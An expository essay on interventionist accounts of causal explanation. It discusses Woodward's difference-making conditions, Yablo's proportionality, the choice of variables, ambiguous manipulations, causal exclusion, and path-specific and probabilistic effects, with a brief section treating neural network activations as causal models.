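# Identifying Explanatory Dependence in Causal Models: Difference-Making, Proportionality and Their Limits

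## Causal models and explanation by dependence

To explain an event causally is to state what it depended on. If a car skids off a wet bend, but the same driver would have got round it at the same speed had it been dry, the wet road is part of the explanation of the crash. The car's colour is not, because the car would have crashed whatever its colour. Philosophers of science make this idea precise with causal models, which consist of variables and equations for how some variables determine others. They use these models to work out what would have happened if something had been different, and so what the outcome depended on.

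On an older view, proposed by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, scientists explain an outcome by deducing it from laws of nature plus the conditions that held beforehand. Ross (2025), in *Explanation in Biology*, recounts why many philosophers gave this view up. Biologists regularly explain things but have hardly any universal laws to deduce them from. Another well-known problem involves a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. But one can just as well deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Causation runs in only one direction, so a causal account avoids this problem.

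Explanations cite causes, but we still have to decide which causes to cite and how to describe them. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the standard example in 1992. A trainer teaches a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else. One day the trainer holds up a scarlet target and the pigeon pecks. Did the pigeon peck because the target was scarlet, or because it was red?

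"Red" seems the better answer, since the bird would also have pecked at a crimson target. But "scarlet" has some merit too, because scarlet was the colour actually in front of the bird, and the bird would not have pecked if the trainer had held up a green target instead. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, grants that this is a toy example but takes it to reflect a general feature of how scientists explain. They often prefer the more abstract description of a cause, and this preference is surprisingly hard to justify.

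Yablo was mainly interested in mental causation. Suppose a brain state guarantees that someone will wince. The person's pain may then seem irrelevant to the wince, on the principle that anything distinct from a sufficient cause is irrelevant. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo answers with the example of a second pigeon, trained to peck at crimson patches. The patch's being crimson was enough for the peck, but it would be absurd to conclude that its being red made no difference. He proposes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither more nor less specific than the effect requires.

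### Variables, equations and interventions

A small example is enough to introduce the parts of a causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill, which two equations can describe in shortened form:

Flame := Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

Each name stands for a variable, which can take at least two values. Igniter is 1 if the cook presses it and 0 if not. Gas level and Flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and Meat cooked runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). Each line is a structural equation, which gives the value of the variable on the left in terms of the variables it directly depends on. The sign ":=" marks the direction of dependence. The flame does not set the gas level, so the equation for Flame cannot be rearranged to solve for Gas level, as it could be in ordinary algebra. Gas level, Igniter and Meat on never appear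 on the left, so their values must come from outside the model. Setting them to 3, 1 and 1 gives a high flame and well-done meat.

The causal graph of the model has an arrow to each variable from every variable in its equation. Here arrows run from *Gas level* and *Igniter* to *Flame*, and from *Flame* and *Meat on* to *Meat cooked*. The graph contains less information than the equations. It shows that the flame depends on the gas, but not how much. Both the graph and the equations also rely on many conditions that they leave out. For example, there would be no flame at any gas level without oxygen, but the model has no variable for oxygen, so it applies only where there is enough.

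To intervene on a variable is to set its value in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. For example, someone could use kerosene and a match to produce a low flame regardless of the gas level. In the model, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(Flame = 1), or do(x) for short when it is clear which variable takes the value x. When we solve the model again, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the change passes only forward along the arrows. By contrast, if we saw a low flame on a grill that nobody had tampered with, and knew that the igniter was pressed, we could infer that the gas was low.

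In probabilistic models, this difference between seeing and doing can be large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Cheryl, who on one day in five has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas don't affect her migraines, but eating one is a sign of the deficiency, so the chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If a coin flip decided whether she eats a banana, her eating one would be unrelated to her potassium level, and the chance of a migraine would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whichever way the coin landed. In symbols, Pr(migraine | banana) is about 0.65 and Pr(migraine | do(banana)) is 0.26.

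A change counts as an intervention only if it meets certain conditions. The philosopher James Woodward, whose 2003 book is the main source for interventionism, laid down four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) sets out. A trial of a drug for high blood pressure can illustrate these conditions if a coin flip decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo.

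- The flip must influence whether a patient takes the drug.
- It must do so alone, so that education and health insurance, which ordinarily affect who takes medicine, no longer matter.
- It must affect blood pressure only by way of the drug. This is what the placebo is for: without it, patients in the drug group might relax simply because they knew that they were getting treatment.
- It must be statistically independent of anything else that affects blood pressure, such as diet.

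The conditions are themselves about what influences what, so they cannot be used to define causation in non-causal terms. But this circularity is not vicious, because the conditions do not presuppose that the drug affects blood pressure, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

An intervention does not need a person to carry it out. Any process that meets the conditions counts, even a purely hypothetical one. In Ross's example, the moon's position causes the tides. Nobody can move the moon, but we can use physics to work out what the tides would do if it were somewhere else, and interventionists require only that.

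### Kinds of causal claim, and dependence that is not causal

"Smoking causes cancer" is a type-level claim, about smoking and cancer in general. "Chris's smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about a single case. Either kind of claim can be true without a corresponding true claim of the other kind. Suppose a golfer's ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever drunk one. Philosophers disagree about which kind of claim is more basic. For explanation, it matters more that evidence for one kind can be far from sufficient to establish the other.

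Several other relations can be mistaken for causal dependence. One is correlation, as in the case of Cheryl's bananas. Ross gives the standard example, a barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm well, but low air pressure causes both, and forcing the needle down would not cause rain.

Pistons, cylinders and a camshaft make up an engine, but they don't cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, most philosophers who write about mechanisms treat this relation between parts and wholes as non-causal, even though the parts act causally on one another. Scarlet and red are related in a different way, but just as closely. Anyone who paints a target scarlet also paints it red, and the paint does not first produce scarlet, which then produces red. It would therefore be a mistake to put both colours into a model and draw an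 arrow between them.

Explanations can also rely on mathematical dependence. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its surface area grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, which helps to explain why there is a limit to how big animals can get. The relation between length and volume can be worked out on paper, without experiments on animals, and no intervention could break it. Ross counts such explanations as legitimate and non-causal. Michael Strevens, who has a rival account of explanation, holds that they too work by conveying causal information. Woodward's account is not meant to cover them, so it is compatible with either view.

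### Woodward's account of explanation

On Woodward's account, what needs explaining (the explanandum) is that some variable took one value rather than another. An explanation must include a causal generalisation relating the explanandum to other variables and a statement of the values those variables actually had. Together, these must allow one to derive the outcome. Unlike on Hempel's account, one must also be able to use the generalisation to work out how the outcome would have differed if those values had been different.

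The electric field around a long straight wire with charge spread evenly along it has strength λ/(2πrε₀) at distance r, where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a physical constant. A physicist explains this by deriving the formula from Coulomb's law, which relates charges to forces, together with the shape of the wire and the distribution of the charge. The formula can be used to answer some what-if questions. For instance, the field would be half as strong at twice the distance. Coulomb's law can be used to answer many more, such as what the field would be if the wire were bent into a loop, or if the same charge were spread over a flat sheet or a sphere. The explanation leaves out the colour of the wire because repainting the wire would not change the field.

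For Woodward, an explanatory generalisation need not be a law of nature. Hooke's law, on which a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched, fails once the spring breaks. Within its range, it correctly describes how the force would change if the spring were stretched more or less, and Woodward counts it as explanatory for that reason. His account therefore suits biology and the social sciences, where generalisations nearly always have exceptions.

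The account also uses what-if questions to deal with an old puzzle of Wesley Salmon's. A man takes birth control pills as directed and does not get pregnant. If nobody who takes the pills as directed gets pregnant, it follows that he won't. The deduction is valid, but it is a ridiculous explanation of why he doesn't get pregnant, and the puzzle is to state what is wrong with it.

A one-line model helps:

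Pregnant := Susceptible × (1 − Pill)

Susceptible is 1 for a person who would become pregnant without the pill, and 0 for everyone else. When Susceptible is 1, do(Pill = 0) changes Pregnant from 0 to 1. For Salmon's man, Susceptible is 0, so Pregnant stays at 0 whether or not he takes the pill. The generalisation is correct and the man did take the pills, but the proposed explanation fails at the third part because changing Pill would not have changed the outcome in his circumstances. His being a man explains the outcome. A factor can therefore be a type-level cause without explaining the outcome in a particular case.

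Woodward bases explanations on claims about what would have happened, but he declines to say what makes those claims true. Some metaphysicians think this leaves out the most important thing, since something ought to make them true, perhaps the powers of objects or the laws of nature. Woodward replies that ordinary science can explain why such claims are true. The theory of gravity, for example, explains why a bottle would fall if someone let go of it. One can use his account while leaving open whether a further, purely philosophical explanation is needed.

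The pigeon is more of a problem. It stops pecking if the scarlet target is replaced with a green one, and also if a red target is replaced with one that is not red. Both "scarlet" and "red" can therefore figure in explanations with all three of Woodward's parts, and nothing so far favours one over the other. If the better explanation is the one that answers more what-if questions, the most detailed explanation available might always seem best, and Franklin-Hall argues that on Woodward's early formulations it is. The basic account rules out the explanation that cites birth control pills, but it allows many explanations that differ in how finely they describe the same cause.

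### Neural networks as causal models

Trained neural networks raise the same question in a setting where experiments are cheap. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by way of a long series of simple calculations. It first encodes the input as a list of numbers. These go through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list from earlier ones, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations. In the simplest kind of layer, each activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, plus a constant, passed through a fixed function f:

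hⱼ := f(w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + bⱼ)

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights w and the constants b. It adjusts them gradually until the outputs are good enough, and after that they normally stay fixed. The formula is already a structural equation. Activations are the variables, the order of the layers gives the direction of the arrows, and the input supplies the values that come from outside. An intervention overwrites an activation partway through the calculation and lets the later layers continue from there. Biologists have nothing like this degree of access to a brain. But people who ask why a network gave a certain answer want to hear about things like the subject of a sentence or the sum of two numbers, not a list of several million activations, and the program has no variables named for such things.

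Anyone looking for an explanation in a causal model, whether of a pigeon or of a neural network, does best to begin by specifying the outcome, the alternative it is contrasted with, and the variables that could explain it. The next step is to test whether changing each candidate variable changes the outcome. Several candidates may pass, and some of them may have been idle on the occasion in question, so explaining a single case also requires finding the actual cause. The next problem, which the pigeon example illustrates, is how specifically to describe that cause and how to compute the answer. After that, one must determine when lower-level detail can safely be left out. With a neural network, one must also show that the variables in the explanation correspond to something in the activations, check whether a rival explanation would pass the same test, and make sure that the interventions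 have not pushed the network into states it would never otherwise reach.

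## Setting the question and choosing candidate variables

When a pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, one person may ask why it pecked rather than doing nothing, and another may ask why it pecked so hard. These questions can have different answers. Suppose the target's colour settles whether the bird pecks, and its hunger settles how hard:

Force := Red × Hunger

Red is 1 for a red target and 0 for any other. Hunger is 2 for a bird that has gone without breakfast and 1 for a bird that has just eaten. On this occasion the target was red and the bird was hungry, so Force was 2. If the question is why Force was 2 rather than 0, the answer is that the target was red, since feeding the bird first would only have lowered Force to 1. If the question is why Force was 2 rather than 1, the answer is that the bird was hungry, since a green target would have lowered Force to 0.

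The alternative is therefore part of the explanandum. People usually leave it to context, which can make two correct answers look like rivals. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, give the example of a bushfire that one person attributes to lightning and another to climate change. Both can be right, because the first explains the fire as a matter of weather and the second as a matter of climate. Lightning and a discarded match, however, are competing answers to the same question, and it is very unlikely that both started the fire.

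People choose which question to ask based on what they care about, but their interests do not change the answer. A trainer who is interested only in hunger cannot make hunger the reason why this bird pecked rather than not, because the bird would have pecked whether or not it was hungry. Explanations are relative to a question without being a matter of opinion, much as distances are relative to a starting point.

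### Checks on the variables

Interventionists place few restrictions on what can count as a variable. Franklin-Hall points out that Woodward lets a variable stand for more or less anything that can vary, provided it has at least two values, since a variable with only one value could not be changed. But Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, also holds that some choices are better than others, because many methods of causal inference yield different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables the researcher uses.

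In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald lists three further conditions that everyone in this literature accepts. The values of a variable must exclude one another, they must be exhaustive, and different variables must be distinct. A colour variable with the values "red" and "scarlet" fails the first condition because a scarlet target has both values. One with the values "red" and "green" fails the second if a target might be blue. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" meets both conditions.

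If two things can happen together, they need separate variables. McDonald applies this to the death of Socrates in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*. Socrates could have both drunk hemlock and eaten hemlock leaves, so the two acts need separate variables, though some philosophers treat them as two values of one variable.

Variables are distinct if their values can occur in every combination without logical or conceptual conflict. In Franklin-Hall's example of a car crash, the road could be wet or dry and the driver angry or serene, and all four combinations are possible. Two variables would not be distinct if one represented whether the car was going at 50 mph or 20 mph and the other whether it was going faster than 30 mph. Two of the four combinations would be impossible, since a car going at 50 mph must be going faster than 30 and a car going at 20 mph cannot be. Distinct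 variables may still affect one another. A wet road might make the driver angry, but there is no contradiction in an angry driver on a dry road.

These checks depend on what counts as possible. McDonald notes that if a factory makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, those two values are exhaustive for its chips, though not for paint chips in general. (Franklin-Hall uses the same two colours in a counterexample to proportionality.) Distinctness can also depend on such assumptions. Suppose pulling a lever sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and both tracks lead to the same station. If there could only have been one train, which track it took is a single variable, and the train would have arrived either way. If there could have been a second train, whether each track was occupied is a separate variable. We can then suppose that the left track would have stayed empty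 whether or not the lever was pulled, so the train arrived only because somebody pulled it. McDonald observes that most people would say the lever was not a cause, which favours the first model.

This is a more serious kind of relativity than relativity to the choice of question. Some philosophers add that a model should include only serious possibilities, partly to avoid saying that the Queen killed your plants by failing to water them. If our interests determine which possibilities are serious, they also partly determine what counts as the cause in a particular case. McDonald points out that one could accept this and still think that the underlying dependence relations hold whatever our interests are. That seems the right view, provided that whoever gives the explanation states which possibilities they allowed.

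### Comparing causes and comparing descriptions

Franklin-Hall uses distinctness to separate two kinds of comparison between explanations. If one explanation of the crash cites the wet road and another cites the driver's anger, she calls the comparison horizontal, because the variables are distinct. Both explanations can be correct, and someone who knows both knows more about the crash. If one explanation cites a speed of 50 mph and another a speed above 30 mph, the comparison is vertical, because both describe the car's speed, one more precisely than the other. Listing both as causes would count the speed twice. The choice between "scarlet" and "red" is also vertical.

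An explanation can also be made more detailed by adding further causal relations. Pressing the accelerator makes a car speed up, and a mechanic can add what each part of the engine does in between. Replacing "above 30 mph" with "50 mph" only describes one cause more finely. Franklin-Hall sets aside cases like the mechanic's because, on Woodward's account, one can always answer more what-if questions with the mechanic's explanation. Real explanations often differ in both ways, so it may take some work to tell which difference a disagreement is about.

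### Interventions with no single effect

A variable can pass all these checks and still be a poor candidate. The standard example is total cholesterol, which comes from Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol helps to prevent it. With invented numbers and a very crude measure of risk:

Total = LDL + HDL

Risk := LDL − HDL

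The first line has an ordinary equals sign because it is a definition, not a causal claim. Suppose a doctor wants to set a patient's total to 200. If this consists of 150 LDL and 50 HDL, the risk is 100. If it consists of 120 LDL and 80 HDL, the risk is 40. So do(Total = 200) has no single effect on the risk. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a patient who goes from 120 LDL and 80 HDL to 130 LDL and 50 HDL lowers the total from 200 to 180 but doubles the risk from 40 to 80.

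Spirtes and Scheines call this kind of manipulation ambiguous. Holding one component fixed doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the effect depends on which component is held fixed. Each extra unit of total cholesterol adds one unit of risk if HDL is fixed, but reduces risk by one unit if LDL is fixed. Dong (2022) explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that holding one component fixed turns an intervention on the total into an intervention on the other component.

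In Spirtes and Scheines's own version, each kind of cholesterol is either low or high, and the total is medium when one is low and the other high. The chance of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high. A researcher who wants to know the effect of setting the total to medium could report both figures, average them according to how likely each combination is, or say that the available information does not settle the matter. Reporting one figure as the effect would be misleading, but a randomised trial would produce only one. If the trial drug worked by raising HDL, the result would be 0.1, and nothing in the data would show that another drug might have given 0.8. Randomisation does not solve this problem because it deals with confounding, whereas the ambiguity here arises because there are two ways to make the total medium.

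Methods that infer causes from observational data can also go wrong. Spirtes and Scheines add a second disease that depends only on HDL. In their example, high total cholesterol requires high HDL, so the chance of the disease is 0.9 with a high total and 0.2 with a low one. Yet a method that assumes manipulations are unambiguous gives the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on this disease. A method that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell".

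Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the chance of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, and a medium total gives 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total now has a determinate intervention effect on heart disease, meaning that the effect is the same whatever mix of cholesterol makes up the total. The effect on the other disease remains indeterminate. Whether total cholesterol is a good explanatory variable therefore depends on the outcome being explained.

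Dong notes that coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases, so it can be reasonable to accept a little ambiguity. If there is too much, researchers can replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL, or regroup the underlying states so that all those in a group have the same effect. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, puts more weight on practical limits and argues that researchers should justify their variables by the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to them. This is a good reason to use total cholesterol if researchers can measure nothing else, but the intervention is still just as ambiguous, so they should report a range of effects.

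An effect can also vary because circumstances vary. A headache pill may work for some patients and not for others, and a given level of biodiversity may make one ecosystem more stable than another because their species interact differently. In these cases it does help to hold the circumstances fixed. Ecologists can compare ecosystems with similar interactions between species and still be studying the effect of biodiversity.

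### Baumgartner's objection

To change total cholesterol, one has to change LDL or HDL. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that on Woodward's original definitions this rules out any intervention on such a higher-level variable. His example is Shamus, who believes that speculative assets will make him rich and reaches for the phone to call his banker. Let M be the belief, P the brain state that realises it, and P* the contraction of his muscles. M supervenes on P, which means that M cannot change unless P changes too. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

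1. M causes P* only if some possible intervention on M would change P*.
2. An intervention on M must be statistically independent of any other cause of P* that does not act through M.
3. P is such a cause, because it affects the muscles and does not cause the belief that it realises.
4. Anything that changes M also changes P.

There are therefore no interventions on M, so M does not cause P*. Telling Shamus about a credit crunch would relax his arm, but it would also change his brain state, so it would not count as an intervention on the belief. The argument also applies to non-mental properties. A target cannot stop being red while its exact shade stays the same, so being red could not cause the peck either.

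Jaegwon Kim had already argued that physical causes leave no causal role for mental ones. He assumed that physical events have sufficient physical causes and that events do not routinely have two sufficient causes at once. Baumgartner needs neither assumption. Woodward's account can allow an effect to have two sufficient causes. For example, if neurons B and C are each enough to make D fire, an experimenter can keep C silent and vary B. M and P are a problem because no experimenter could ever vary one and hold the other fixed.

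In 2008 Woodward suggested that a causal claim is ill-defined, rather than false, if the relevant intervention is impossible. As Baumgartner points out, this doesn't help someone who wants to say that Shamus's belief moved his arm. Woodward gives a better reply in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), where he argues that arguments like Baumgartner's are mistaken about what we should hold fixed. In the version published in 2015, he revises the definition of an intervention so that its conditions no longer apply to variables connected to the cause by supervenience or by definition. An intervention on the belief may then also change the brain state.

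The revision makes sense because experimenters hold things fixed to rule out rival explanations. In the blood pressure trial, for example, a difference in diet could have accounted for the result. The brain state is not a rival explanation of that sort. Vera Hoffmann-Kolss, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, illustrates the idea with rainfall. To find out whether more than 70 millimetres of rain in a month affects a plant's growth, it would be pointless to hold the exact amount of rain fixed.

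A higher-level variable can count as a cause without explaining well. Total cholesterol counts as a cause of heart disease on the revised definition, because some ways of changing it change the risk. Woodward's reply allows for interventions on the total, but they are still ambiguous because their effect on the risk depends on how the total is changed.

### Models that mix levels

Hoffmann-Kolss argues that the revised definition exempts too many variables from being held fixed. Suppose people take a useless pill with a large glass of water, and the water relieves their headaches. A fair test of the pill must hold the water fixed. Now define a variable Match, which is 1 if a person takes both the pill and the water or neither, and 0 if they take only one. Match and Water together determine whether the person took the pill, though neither does so alone, so Pill formally supervenes on the two,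 and Water is an essential part of what it supervenes on. The definition therefore doesn't require the experimenter to hold Water fixed, and it counts the useless pill as a cure for headaches.

Match is obviously contrived, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes every variable like it. Hoffmann-Kolss shows that a ban on variables built out of others in the model would still allow more complicated constructions. She thinks the solution has to draw on metaphysics, perhaps on a theory of which properties are natural, or of which facts hold in virtue of others.

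Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, proposes a different rule. An intervention on X to test its effect on Y must be independent of another cause Z only if X, Y and Z can all appear in one model whose variables are distinct. The pill, the water and the headache can appear in one such model, so we must hold the water fixed when we intervene on the pill. Shamus's belief, his brain state and his arm movement cannot, so we may let his brain state change when we intervene on his belief.

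This rule needs a distinction between what the laws of nature rule out and what is impossible in a stronger sense. A pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g the strength of gravity, so for a given g the laws prevent the length and the period from varying independently. If that meant they were not distinct, a pendulum's length could not cause its period. Hoffmann-Kolss regards the distinction between the two kinds of impossibility as defensible but possibly controversial. She also thinks there is good reason to allow mixed models, which contain both causal relations and relations such as supervenience, because complex models in the life sciences often include both. A model with only the belief and the arm movement is not mixed, even though it spans two levels.

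When choosing an explanation, it seems safer to keep the levels in separate models. People already make the distinction Weslake needs when they say that a pendulum's length in metres causes its period but not its length in feet. Separating the levels loses little information, since one can state separately which brain states realise which beliefs.

Another difficulty, which Hoffmann-Kolss credits to Thomas Blanchard, is that if we stop holding the parts fixed, a property of a whole can count as a cause even when only one part matters. Suppose two boxes sit side by side, with only one on a scale. Some changes to their combined weight would change the reading, so the combined weight counts as a cause of it. Weslake's rule gives the same result, because the combined weight and the separate weights are not distinct. In this case, at least, we can apply the lesson of the cholesterol example. Setting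 the combined weight to 10 kilograms could put 8 kilograms on the scale or 2, so it has no determinate effect on the reading, and the weight of the box on the scale is the better variable.

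## Testing whether a variable makes a difference

To find out whether the colour of a target affects the pigeon, the trainer can swap the scarlet target for a green one and see whether the bird stops pecking. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, states the condition behind this test, for a cause X, an effect Y and background circumstances B:

(M*) X causes Y in B if and only if some intervention that changes the value of X would change the value of Y.

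Woodward calls a variable that meets this condition a difference-maker. He also considers a stricter condition, (M**), under which every intervention in B that changes X from x₁ to x₂ must change Y from y₁ to y₂.

The two conditions give different results for a variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet". Painting a scarlet target blue makes it not scarlet and stops the pecking, so the variable satisfies (M*). Painting it crimson also makes it not scarlet, but the bird keeps pecking, so the variable does not satisfy (M**). A variable with the values "red" and "not red" satisfies both.

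(M**) fits the way interventionists usually read what-if claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the claim that Y would be y if an intervention set X to x is true only if every such intervention would be followed by y. By that standard, the claim that the pigeon would not peck if the target were not scarlet is false, because "not scarlet" is ambiguous in the same way as a total cholesterol of 200. Under (M**), it is false that the scarlet colour causes the pecking, so there is no puzzle about why "red" is the better answer.

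But (M**) also seems to make many ordinary causal claims false. Woodward cites an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which Y is a function of X that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3 and Y is 6, it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6. Yet if the cause variable has only the values "3" and "not 3", setting X to 22 changes it to "not 3" but leaves Y at 6.

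(M**) is also less strict than it looks, because a single pair of values is enough to satisfy it. In Spirtes and Scheines's example of the disease that depends only on HDL, total cholesterol passes because raising it from low to high always raises the chance of disease, even though setting it to medium has no single effect. A colour variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan also passes, though it leaves out every other colour. Woodward regards the two conditions as alternative ways of tidying up causal language and mostly uses (M*). That seems reasonable for a first test, since choosing between "scarlet" and "red" needs a further criterion under either condition.

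### Total, direct and contributing causes

A variable can fail (M*) and still have effects. The standard example, which Germund Hesslow introduced in 1976, is the contraceptive pill. The pill promotes thrombosis, or blood clotting, by producing a chemical in the blood. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. Let P be 1 for a woman who takes the pill and 0 for one who doesn't, let G be 1 if she becomes pregnant, and let T be her risk of thrombosis. In a very simplified model:

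G := 1 − P

T := P + G

Without the pill, G is 1 and T is 0 + 1 = 1. With the pill, G is 0 and T is 1 + 0 = 1. No intervention on P alone changes T, so the pill fails (M*). But if a second intervention holds G at 0, as if the woman could not become pregnant, taking the pill raises T from 0 to 1. If we hold G at 1 instead, the pill also raises T by 1, from 1 to 2.

Woodward therefore distinguishes several kinds of type-level cause. X is a total cause of Y if it passes (M*). X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed at some value. X is a contributing cause of Y if it affects Y along at least one route, regardless of its effects along other routes. In this model, the pill is a direct cause of thrombosis but not a total cause.

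To check the route through pregnancy, we can add the blood chemical, C, to the model:

C := P

T := C + G

If we hold C at 0 and switch P from 0 to 1, T falls from 1 to 0, so the pill contributes −1 through pregnancy. It contributes +1 through the chemical. In the larger model the pill is no longer a direct cause, because it cannot affect T when C and G are both held fixed. Weinberger notes in *Path-Specific Effects* that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. He also shows that we can measure the effect through pregnancy without knowing about the chemical. We keep P at 0 and set G to 0, the value it would have had if the woman had taken the pill. T again falls from 1 to 0.

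In a linear model, these effects add up to a total effect of ab + c, where a is the change in the intermediate variable per unit of the cause, b is the change in the outcome per unit of the intermediate variable, and c is the direct change in the outcome per unit of the cause. For the pill, the total effect is (−1 × 1) + 1 = 0.

The calculation is harder when causes interact. Suppose the chemical added nothing to the risk of a woman who was already pregnant:

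T := P × (1 − G) + G

The pill now makes a direct difference of 1 if we hold G at 0 and no difference if we hold G at 1. Weinberger, following Pearl, holds the intermediate variable at the value it would have taken without the change. In this model, a woman who does not take the pill becomes pregnant, so we hold G at 1, and the direct effect of starting the pill is 0. A woman who takes the pill does not become pregnant, so we hold G at 0, and with G held there, stopping the pill would lower her risk from 1 to 0. Anyone who reports a direct effect should state which change they mean, because starting and stopping the pill have different direct effects.

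Which kind of cause matters depends on what one wants to explain. A health service needs the total effect to predict how handing out the pill would change the number of clots. But a total effect of zero would not explain why women who cannot become pregnant get more clots when they take the pill.

### How a test can mislead

A manipulation of one variable may also change another cause of the outcome. The moon's pull causes the tides, but anything heavy enough to drag the moon out of position might also pull on the sea directly. It would then be unclear how much of any change in the tides was due to the moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be no physically possible process that moves the moon without affecting the tides in some other way, in which case the intervention can only be hypothetical.

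Holding too much fixed can also hide an effect. In an example Weinberger recounts from Ellery Eells and Sober, you telephone a friend, the phone rings, and the friend picks it up. Given that the phone is ringing, it makes no difference whether you are the one calling. But your call caused your friend to pick up by making the phone ring. A test for a total cause must therefore let the steps between cause and effect change.

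In other cases the circumstances suppress the effect. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, so in a vacuum chamber the test would show no difference. (M*) allows for this because it applies to particular background circumstances, so striking can be a cause in some circumstances and not in others. A backup cause can also hide an effect. If a second gene takes over whenever a geneticist disables the first, the geneticist has to keep the second one inactive to see what the first does.

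Finally, an experimenter may try too few values. In Shapiro and Sober's example, someone who compared only X = 3 with X = 22 would get Y = 6 both times and might conclude that X was irrelevant. A single change in Y under a genuine intervention shows that X is a difference-maker, but finding no change is much weaker evidence that it isn't, unless the experimenter has tried every value or has another reason to think the untried ones would give the same result.

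### Effects that are matters of chance

Smoking does not guarantee cancer, so the test needs to cover changes in probability. X is a difference-maker for Y if it has two values, x and x′, for which

Pr(Y | do(x)) ≠ Pr(Y | do(x′)).

Researchers often report the difference in the average value of Y, but an intervention can make a difference to Y without changing its average. For example, if an intervention replaces a guaranteed payment of £1 with an even chance of £0 or £2, the average payment stays the same, but the probabilities of the possible payments change.

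As in the pigeon example, the alternatives matter. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, discusses a drug trial in which patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. If equal numbers of patients get the placebo and the strong dose, their average chance of recovery is 0.55, so the moderate dose seems to do harm. If more than five get the placebo for every two who get the strong dose, the average falls below 0.4 and the moderate dose seems to help. Yet the effect of a dose on one patient should not depend on what doctors give to the others.

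"Not a moderate dose" is ambiguous in the same way as "not scarlet", because it covers alternatives with different effects. Hitchcock solves this by using the dose as the variable and giving the chance of recovery at each dose. A moderate dose doubles the chance of recovery relative to the placebo but more than halves it relative to a strong dose. On Hitchcock's view, there is no further question of whether the moderate dose is a positive or a negative cause.

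Before interventionism, Salmon proposed a test that used ordinary probabilities. In *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, Lüchinger (2022) explains that Salmon counts a factor B as statistically relevant to A within a group C if Pr(A | C, B) ≠ Pr(A | C). The test handles Salmon's own puzzle about men who take birth control pills, because the pills make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy. But statistical relevance doesn't guarantee causation. In another example, Cheryl's bananas are statistically relevant to her migraines but have no effect on them.

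Statistical relevance can even mislead us about the direction of an effect. Hitchcock describes how smoking could appear to protect people from lung cancer if smokers were less likely to work with asbestos. Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking raises the chance of cancer from 1 to 5 per cent for people who do not work with asbestos, and from 20 to 30 per cent for people who do. If one smoker in ten works with asbestos but six non-smokers in ten do, then 7.5 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with 12.4 per cent of non-smokers. Now suppose half the population smokes and we could intervene on smoking without changing anyone's job. The cancer rate would be 13.75 per cent if everyone smoked and 7.65 per cent if nobody did.

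The usual remedy is to compare people who are alike in other respects, such as smokers and non-smokers who all work with asbestos. But choosing those respects requires some causal knowledge. In Weinberger's example of a bathtub, the rate at which water flows in and the size of the drain may be unrelated. Among tubs with the same depth of water, however, those with bigger drains will tend to have faster taps. Holding the depth fixed creates a correlation between two variables that do not affect each other.

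Lüchinger nevertheless treats statistical relevance as necessary for explanation, since it seems absurd to explain an outcome by something statistically independent of it. Hesslow's pill example is a problem for this view. In the simple model above, taking the pill is independent of thrombosis, but a full explanation of why a woman on the pill has a risk of 1 would still mention the pill.

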